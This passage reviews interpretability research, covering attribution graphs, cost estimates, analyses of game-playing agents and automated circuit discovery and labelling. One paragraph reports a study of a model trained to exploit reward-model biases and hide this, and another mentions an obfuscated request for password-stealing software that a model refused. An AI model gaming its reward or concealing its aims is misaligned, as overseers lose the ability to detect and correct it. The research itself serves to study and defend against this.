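Labels are another source of error. In arithmetic, the researchers could check a feature's response to every possible sum, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such check exists for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

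### Where attribution graphs fail

Attribution graphs take the original model's attention as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues tried a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had picked it. Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained this step in Chinchilla by studying attention heads. Graphs also can't explain how a model continues "Aunt" with "Sally" after seeing the name earlier in a text, although older methods can. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a regression.

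Error nodes also limit how far back a researcher can trace a computation, because they have no readable meaning and nothing in the graph leads into them. In one test, the user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't find out where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones a safety investigator would most want to understand.

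Lindsey and colleagues also analysed a version of the model that its developers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training. One of the biases favoured poems followed by a rhyme about the task. The researchers found features that represented the biases and were active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Suppressing these features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme in one example from about 48% to 12%. When the same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, however, most of the influence came from other features.

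This shows that internal analysis can connect a concealed aim to behaviour. But the researchers already knew how the model had been trained, so they knew what to look for. For concealed aims in general, Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters.

### Success rates and hours of work

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a formal measure, and the examples they published are successes that reveal only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The other two reports contain less information about failures. Wang and colleagues chose a task with an obvious candidate rule, and Lieberum and colleagues chose subjects that Chinchilla was good at. Neither group reports how many other behaviours it tried and abandoned.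 The cases show that hand analysis sometimes works, but not how often it would work on a behaviour that a developer needed to understand.

Figures for the hours spent are even harder to find. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the Claude research, gives an approximate figure of "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words.

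For a rough estimate of the labour cost, we assume that "a few" means three hours, that a specialist's time costs $100 an hour, and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Each prompt then costs $300. With one success in four attempts, each satisfying explanation takes 12 hours and costs $1,200. A developer who wanted to examine 1,000 prompts would need 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work, and would pay $300,000 for about 250 satisfying explanations. At five hours per prompt, the total would be $500,000.

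Longer texts would cost more to analyse. If the work grew in proportion to length, and 30 words took three hours, 3,000 words would take 300 hours and cost $30,000. The work might grow faster, since later words can depend on any of the earlier ones, or more slowly if the same features kept recurring. Anthropic expects to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, before it can analyse the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of thought.

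These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and the hourly rate in particular is only a guess. They also leave out the time needed to develop the method and train the specialists. But they suggest that hand analysis is affordable for a few important cases and far too expensive to use on every answer.

### The cost of feature dictionaries

Someone has to train the features before anyone can draw an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computation this takes for two models in Gemma 2, a family of language models that Google has released for download. Training a transcoder with 2 million features for the version with 2 billion weights would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor, and training one with 5 million features for the version with 9 billion weights would take about 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the training would cost about $630 and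 $11,500, respectively. The larger model has 4.5 times as many weights, but its transcoder takes 18 times as much computation because it has more features, is trained on more text and connects more and wider layers.

They give no such estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they say its largest transcoder was trained on about 16 billion tokens. That is just over five times as many as in the estimate for the 9-billion-weight model, and the transcoder had six times as many features. All else being equal, the computation would be about 32 times as large, or 123,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $370,000 at $3 an hour. The true figure could differ a lot, since Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, and the estimate leaves out smaller trial runs and engineers' pay.

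Storage can also be a large expense. Training a dictionary requires the model's internal values on billions of tokens, and saving them is cheaper than recomputing them for every new dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, reports that the values from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model take up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for 8 billion tokens. Covering all the chosen places in both models takes about 17 pebibytes (19,000 terabytes). Training one autoencoder at full speed also requires reading more than a gibibyte of these values per second. At one gibibyte per second, a single pass through 100 tebibytes takes 28 hours.

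Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for the next version, Gemma Scope 2, nearly six times as much as for the previous one, and trained over a trillion weights in total. The largest model that Gemma Scope 2 covers has 27 billion weights. Storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, although the developers need the data only during training.

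A laboratory has to train a dictionary only once for each model, and can then use it for any number of prompts. It can also share the results. Google DeepMind has released both Gemma Scope collections, and Anthropic (2025) has published software for drawing attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. Researchers from five organisations have since reported on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, that they reproduced and extended the method. Most of the computing needed to study these models has therefore already been done. However, autoencoders did no better than simpler methods in several of the tests described earlier. A company with its own model has to train a new dictionary, and in both cases somebody still has to spend hours reading each graph.

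## Case reports of taking reinforcement learners apart

Researchers have also taken apart networks that play games. These are easier to take apart because they are much smaller than Chinchilla or Claude 3.5 Haiku, and because the game program can supply labels that people would otherwise have to write. The program stores every object's position and records the agent's next action. The most detailed reports cover a platform game, chess, a box-pushing puzzle and mazes.

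### What a CoinRun agent detects

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character must dodge enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level at random. The agent receives one 64×64-pixel image at a time and has no memory. Its only reward is for the coin, so its value estimate is roughly the probability that it will finish the level.

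They used Integrated Gradients, but applied it to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. If A is the layer's list of activations and F is the function that turns them into a value estimate, the scores are

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. These scores divide F(A) − F(0) among the activations. The layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of activations that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. An algorithm combined these channels into a few features. The researchers then looked at the image patches that activated each feature most and labelled it by hand, for example as "coin" or "enemy moving left".

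The features helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one frame, its value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's crouching character for a buzzsaw.

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one feature. If v is the feature's direction, the edit replaces the activations a at each position with a − v(v·a)/‖v‖², which removes the feature and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

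| Version of the agent | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | Levels failed at an enemy moving left | Levels failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected its intended object. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the 0.97%.) But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.2% of levels. Removing the feature therefore had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half, and going further harmed the agent's other abilities. The network evidently has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the analysis missed.

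Hilton did most of the work, while colleagues contributed the editing method, advice on the interface and research direction. They did not need a labelled dataset, but they had redesigned the network to make it easier to read. The most helpful change was using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the object features in one layer. The case is therefore only partly post-hoc, and the same method might have found less in a standard network.

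### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only when they trained the agent on many different CoinRun levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop readable features of a certain kind, such as features for whole objects, if and only if its training varies things of that kind enough. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules, and the readable features were indeed mostly object detectors.

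They tested the idea by varying the number of levels used for training, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The table shows the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on few levels can memorise them. One trained on 100 levels seemed to use irrelevant background objects to keep track of the time left. Training on more levels forces the agent to learn something general, which may also be easier for a person to recognise.

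The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers gave figures of 52.5% and 8.75% for one agent trained on 100 levels. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human concepts in a much stronger agent. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a network with a search program that looks ahead through possible moves. The paper studied only the network, so its results don't fully explain how the system chooses a move.

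Their method needs a list of concepts, each defined by a program that takes a position and returns a number. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that separately scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structures. They then computed the concepts' values for positions from 100,000 recorded games and trained linear probes to predict those values from the network's activations, using about 50,000 to 100,000 positions for each probe.

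Every concept needs a separate probe for each layer and each stage of training, so 116 extra concepts and 20 network layers require 2,320 probes per stage. But training the probes is automatic. Labelling is too, because generations of players and programmers had already identified the concepts and worked out how to calculate them.

The probes predicted many concepts better from the network's activations than from the raw position, so the network had computed relevant information. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when the network's choice of moves also changed quickly. Its value estimates depended mainly on how many pieces each side had at first, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run produced similar results.

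Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, co-authored the study and assessed how AlphaZero's style of play developed. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes measure only correlation, so the study can't show whether the network uses king safety to choose a move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them in advance, because a list of human concepts would miss any that only AlphaZero uses. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations, found as the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies a set of constraints. The constraints can involve a sequence of moves from AlphaZero's search, so a concept can represent the reason for a plan.

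They kept only concepts that passed tests of usefulness and novelty. To test usefulness, they tried to teach the concept to another AI agent that didn't know it. To test novelty, they compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games, and required the concept to contain information found only in the activations from AlphaZero's games.

The concepts that remained had no names, so Schut and colleagues presented them as chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank so it can regroup its pieces on the other side. Four top grandmasters tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices and then took a second test. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had in the first.

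All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style as well as particular concepts. Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. Few other fields have an undisputed measure of skill or experts who could learn from examples without explanation in words.

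### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and can't pull them, so one bad push can make the level impossible. An agent called DRC learned to play Sokoban without a model of the game's rules or a built-in program for searching ahead, such as AlphaZero has. It has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels covering the board, and it updates them three times before every move. It solves more levels when it gets extra updates before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

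Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan in its memory. They labelled each square "up", "down", "left" or "right" by the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if the agent would not push a box off it again. A second set of labels described the agent's own movements. A program can work out both sets once the agent has finished the level. Using 3,000 episodes, they trained a probe with only 160 weights to predict a square's label from the 32 memory values at that square. It did far better than a probe that used the same square of the visible board.

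The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, they built levels with a short path, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory at squares on the short path, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long path. They tested 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and used random directions of similar size for comparison.

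| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits along the probe directions worked much better than random edits, though random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent take the other one. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that an edit to this kind of memory should also be distinguishable from one aimed at the wrong target, which is a harder test than beating random directions.

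### Prediction and control on harder levels

A parallel study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. The probe for boxes predicted their movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the network's memory to change a box's next direction succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. Counting a case as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level raised the rate to 82.5%.

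Their probe for the agent's own movements was much less useful for control. Its F1 score (which accounts for both misses and false alarms) was fairly good, at 72.3% compared with 86.4% for boxes, but edits based on it succeeded only 7.1% of the time on average. A developer who measured only the probe's predictions would have greatly overestimated its influence on the agent.

At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent seems to be gaining time to compute before it makes an irreversible move.

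Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found a simpler description without probes, by inspecting all 96 channels in the agent's three layers by hand. They identified 59 as "path channels", where a high value on a square usually means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Another 16 represented the next action or the positions of objects, and they left the other 21 unlabelled.

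Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Direct edits to the agent-movement channels changed the next action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe by the more generous measure.

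Each channel is laid out like the board, so researchers could read much of the planning algorithm from the weights. Some weights start a path next to the boxes and targets, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so a different route can form. If two routes compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

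This account led to successful predictions. Removing the connections through which two directions suppress each other left both routes active. Making the negative values at certain walls positive produced a plan that went through a wall. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 board. A probe had to replace the output layer for the larger board, because that layer fits only the original size.

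Strong evidence shows that the agent stores a plan and acts on it. It is less clear whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues think it does. The 2024 study found, with low confidence, no sign that the agent calculates a value for each plan, and the 2025 study describes a competition between partial routes. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as search.

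All this work concerns one family of agents, and the network in the 2024 study has only 1.29 million weights. The work took three papers, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI was an author of all three. None of them reports how many hours the work took. The latest describes its result as a partial reverse-engineering, but its main findings held for four other networks trained in the same way, and an automatic method could label those networks' channels.

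### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

Knowing what an agent detects is not enough to know what it is trying to reach. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent heading for the coin would behave the same as one heading for the end. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent in mazes where two such goals are in different places. Other researchers had trained the agent to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the corner.

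Mini and colleagues first looked at behaviour alone. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, they used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the agent had to choose, to predict which way it would go. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 values each. By looking at pictures of the channels, they found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. To test this, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position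 of the cheese, but also some other information that affects the agent.

Setting one of the layer's 32,768 values to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The control was partial, and weaker for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of taking the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. At 0.695, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive later. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the agent must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

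Another result is harder to explain. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the agent's activations made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. A complete account of how the agent pursues cheese would have to explain why only subtraction changed its behavior.

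The six people involved built tools for editing mazes and drawing the agent's preferences, analysed its behaviour statistically and searched the channels by eye. They needed no labelled examples to find the 11 channels, because the cheese's location is easy to see in each maze.

### From small worlds to larger agents

Much of this work was easy for reasons that would not apply to many other agents. A simulator or chess engine supplied the labels, and researchers could build a new level to test an idea. All the networks are convolutional, so their channels keep the layout of the screen or board, and a person can look at a channel and see that it marks the cheese. A language model operating a web browser has no such layout, and nobody has a list of the concepts it ought to contain.

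Even under these conditions, the results were incomplete. The CoinRun agent could still detect buzzsaws, and the maze agent could still find cheese, by means that the researchers had not located. A developer trying to remove a dangerous ability may therefore edit one feature successfully but leave another route to the same ability intact. The missing parts might be harder to find in a larger network such as Chinchilla, which has about 54,000 times as many weights as the Sokoban agent.

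There are some reasons for optimism. Probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero, even though it plays chess at a superhuman level. If the diversity hypothesis is right, agents trained in richer environments may have more readable features. But the Sokoban results vary with network design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without memory, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 study, reproduced only some of their own findings in a similar network.

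Comparable reports on larger or deployed agents are hard to find. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent in Crafter, another simulated game. It changes one thing in the game at a time and records how the agent's value estimate responds, which tests what the agent has learned but does not identify the mechanism. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a more realistic case, a language-model agent that makes mistakes about the elements of web pages. It finds that earlier work on such agents was limited to toy environments or static settings, and that the mechanisms behind their failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

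## Measurements of what automation saves

Researchers have automated two laborious parts of circuit analysis: finding the components behind a behaviour and labelling what those components respond to. Some now also use AI tools to interpret the components. Published measurements show large savings in computing time but rarely cover people's time, which accounted for all of the rough estimate of $1,200 per satisfying explanation.

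### From patching every edge to estimating with gradients

Automatic circuit discovery treats a language model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the kind of patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand, using pairs of prompts that have the same form but different correct answers. It tests each edge separately, so large graphs take a long time. Senthil Kumar ran ACDC only on the two smallest of eight models, where each run took 3.4 to 5.9 hours.

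Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. If a component's output is a on the original prompt and a′ on the other one, the estimated effect of swapping them is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where L measures performance on the task. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation per pair of prompts are enough for the whole graph.

However, a gradient describes only small changes, and a swap can be large. Suppose performance is min(a, 1), with a = 3 and a′ = 0. The swap reduces performance from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP would give an essential edge a score of zero. A refinement, EAP-IG, uses Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope over several points between a′ and a. Here the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimated effect is the correct value, −3 × 1/3 = −1.

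In a real network, the program can sample only a few points, and many components interact. Senthil Kumar compared EAP-IG's scores with exact patching on a simplified graph of GPT-2 with 325 edges. The rank correlation was 0.545, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with −0.055 for a random ranking. The check used only 16 examples, but it suggests the fast method is better for choosing candidates for exact patching than for replacing it.

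### A faster search on networks with known circuits

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without both patching and gradients. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the values of all the chosen components on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones. It looks for the table of coefficients A that minimises

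‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where X contains the recorded values. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero. The ones that remain are the edges of the circuit.

Tests of the method covered 17 tasks and used transformers whose circuits were already known. An error is an edge that the method missed or wrongly included.

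| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. The 33 seconds it saves are worth about three cents at $3 an hour for the processor, and someone still has to work out what the edges do.

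Regression can also connect components that merely tend to be active together. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call the link spurious and suspect that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences.

A practical test of CircuitLasso involved predicting people's professions from short biographies, after training on data in which profession and gender were correlated. To remove the bias, a person still has to look through the features that influence the prediction and switch off those related to gender. For Gemma-2-9B, the computation took 107 seconds with CircuitLasso and 908 seconds with SHIFT, an earlier method based on interventions. After retraining, the corrected classifiers had similar accuracy, 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT.

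Those computation times leave out the manual interpretation of the selected features. CircuitLasso selected 59 features and SHIFT selected 71. If a person spends just one minute on each, the whole job takes about 61 minutes with CircuitLasso and 86 with SHIFT. CircuitLasso's 8.5-fold speedup in computation over SHIFT therefore makes the whole job only 1.4 times as fast.

### Retraining a model to shrink its circuit

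Another way to reduce the work is to change the model so that there is less to explain. Senthil Kumar's method, circuit condensation, starts with the full graph and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights until the reduced circuit gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original model.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

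Across four behaviours and eight models, the condensed circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models. The same search without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. On the task of choosing between two names, the circuit in GPT-2 small shrank from 256 edges to 58.

Condensation took a median of 2.95 hours per run on one A100 processor, ranging from 0.33 hours for GPT-2 to 17.5 for Qwen3-4B. Testing every edge of the smaller circuit was 3.6 times as fast. If such an analysis originally took a minute, it would now take about 17 seconds, saving 43. At that rate, about 245 analyses would save as much time as the median training run took.

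The number of analyses needed to make up the time spent on a run depends on how long each analysis takes. Senthil Kumar timed only one case, the GPT-2 names task, where analysis time fell from 137 seconds to 38. At that saving, it takes 107 analyses to make up the time of a median run, but only 12 for the much shorter GPT-2 run. There is no comparable timing for the larger models.

The saving is greater when the number of tests grows faster than the number of edges. A circuit with 256 edges has 32,640 pairs of edges, while one with 58 has 1,653, about a twentieth as many. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges, and eleven of those had no superfluous edges. In the worst case, the program had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough, the kind of excess that Adolfi and colleagues predicted for fast search methods. Nobody could have run this check without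 condensation, because the smallest comparable circuit in an unmodified model had 68 edges and so about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

However, the procedure retrains the model, so the circuit it finds belongs to a different model. On the chosen task, the circuit gave the same answer as the original model for a median of 96.5% of test examples. On Wikipedia text that the procedure had not used, the retrained model with all its edges restored had a median perplexity 9% higher than the original's, and about 70% higher in the worst case. It was also 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

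Senthil Kumar made a more direct comparison on the names task by changing the signal that the inhibition heads send to the name movers and checking whether the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. It did for 93.0% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The account therefore fits the retrained model better than the one it was meant to explain, probably because the original has other routes to the same answer. The condensed circuit leaves out 9 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, including 3 of the 8 backup name movers.

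A developer could avoid the mismatch by deploying the retrained model, but it performs worse, and the explanation would no longer be purely post-hoc. Retraining also simplifies only the chosen behaviour. At the median time, 1,000 behaviours would take 2,950 processor-hours, or about $8,900 at $3 an hour. This is much less than the $300,000 estimated for analysing 1,000 prompts by hand, but it excludes writing paired prompts for each behaviour and interpreting the circuits.

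### Automatic labels for neurons and features

Once a program has found the important components, someone has to describe them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this step in 2023. They ran a large collection of text through GPT-2 and recorded the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4, a much larger model, then described what each neuron's passages had in common. To score each description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations on text, and a program compared the predictions with the real values.

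Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that the strongest activations often don't show what caused them. One feature they studied in Gemma-2-2B was active on many unrelated nouns. They found the common pattern only by tracing which earlier words had contributed, such as "the", "this" and "former". The feature responded to things the text had already mentioned or was pointing to. Another feature was active on the word "on", but it mainly made the model write phrases such as "the basis of".

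The CircuitLens method takes 100 passages per feature and hides the words that did not contribute to the feature's activation. It then groups passages in which the same parts of the network activated the feature, and a language model describes each group. The CircuitLens paper reports the approximate time on one A100 processor.

| Step | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Record activations for all layers (once per model) | 5 |
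| Analyse what activates 1,000 features | 8 |
| Trace their effects on the next 5 tokens | 4 more |
| Trace their effects on the next 15 tokens instead | 12 more |

The feature dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B contain about 426,000 features (16,384 for each of 26 layers). At 8 processor-hours per thousand features, analysing all of them would take about 3,400 hours and cost roughly $10,000. Tracing effects on 15 tokens would raise the cost to about $26,000. These figures exclude the cost of the language model that writes the descriptions. A person who spent three minutes on each feature would need 21,300 hours, which would cost $2.1 million at $100 an hour. Automatic labelling is far cheaper than manual labelling, provided the labels are good enough.

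Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested WeightLens, which needs neither a collection of text nor a language model. It uses the weights to find words that should activate a feature, then runs each word through the model by itself and keeps the ones that do. This produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B, so these easier features now take very little work to describe. The rest mostly depend on context, and descriptions based on activations were also poor for them.

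A confirmed description can still be incomplete. One feature's existing label was "snippets of python code using matplotlib" (a library for drawing graphs). WeightLens instead confirmed the word "receptor", which also activates the feature. It rejected "plots" because that word has no effect without the surrounding code.

A language model also graded the descriptions. Every method got low grades for whether changing a feature has the effect its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues blame this partly on redundancy in the network, since changing one feature rarely makes much difference. They also warn that using one opaque model to explain another may produce unfaithful explanations. Checking labels by hand soon costs as much as producing them. At three minutes each, checking 1% of Gemma-2-2B's labels would take 213 hours and cost about $21,000.

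### Models that answer questions about activations

Feature labels are fixed and may not cover an investigator's question. Researchers have therefore trained language models, such as the Activation Oracles of late 2025, to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An investigator might ask what subject the other network may be about to mention, without collecting labelled examples and training a probe for that question.

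This moves most of the work into training the reader network, which can then answer many questions. But that network is also opaque, and it may give a plausible answer that has little to do with the activations. One check is to give it activations from an unrelated text and see whether its answer changes. As with a probe, even a correct answer doesn't show that the model being explained uses the information.

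### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable

Researchers developed the sparse autoencoders and transcoders behind these features because they found single neurons too confusing to read. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that they were largely mistaken. Cammarata worked on the 2023 labelling project and the CoinRun study, and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. If he is right, developers could often avoid training feature dictionaries.

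His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote used it to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. He had studied the network for thousands of hours, but once he looked for a pattern, he saw it in about five seconds, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. A revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

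In language models, he attributes most of the apparent confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns as it learns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. They count each neuron's positive and negative directions separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates in *I Can See Everything*, as quoted by thezvi, that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights and has promised a technical companion paper.

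*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, compares two attempts to interpret neurons in the same model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference. A looser standard might explain part of it, because the 2023 project scored descriptions by how well they predicted activations, while the new figure only requires "one main meaning". thezvi, who considers the work important, also warns that the 1.7% is not comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B.

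Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A general enough description can cover almost any set of examples, so a stricter test would be whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new ones, including weak responses.

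The AI tools also need testing, because the labour they save depends on how often their descriptions are wrong and how long people take to find the errors. Senthil Kumar describes some of the human work that remained in another project, a study of circuit condensation. AI tools helped to write code, run experiments and suggest controls, but people reviewed the code by hand and checked the reported results against the saved output. The paper does not record how long this took or how many mistakes they found.

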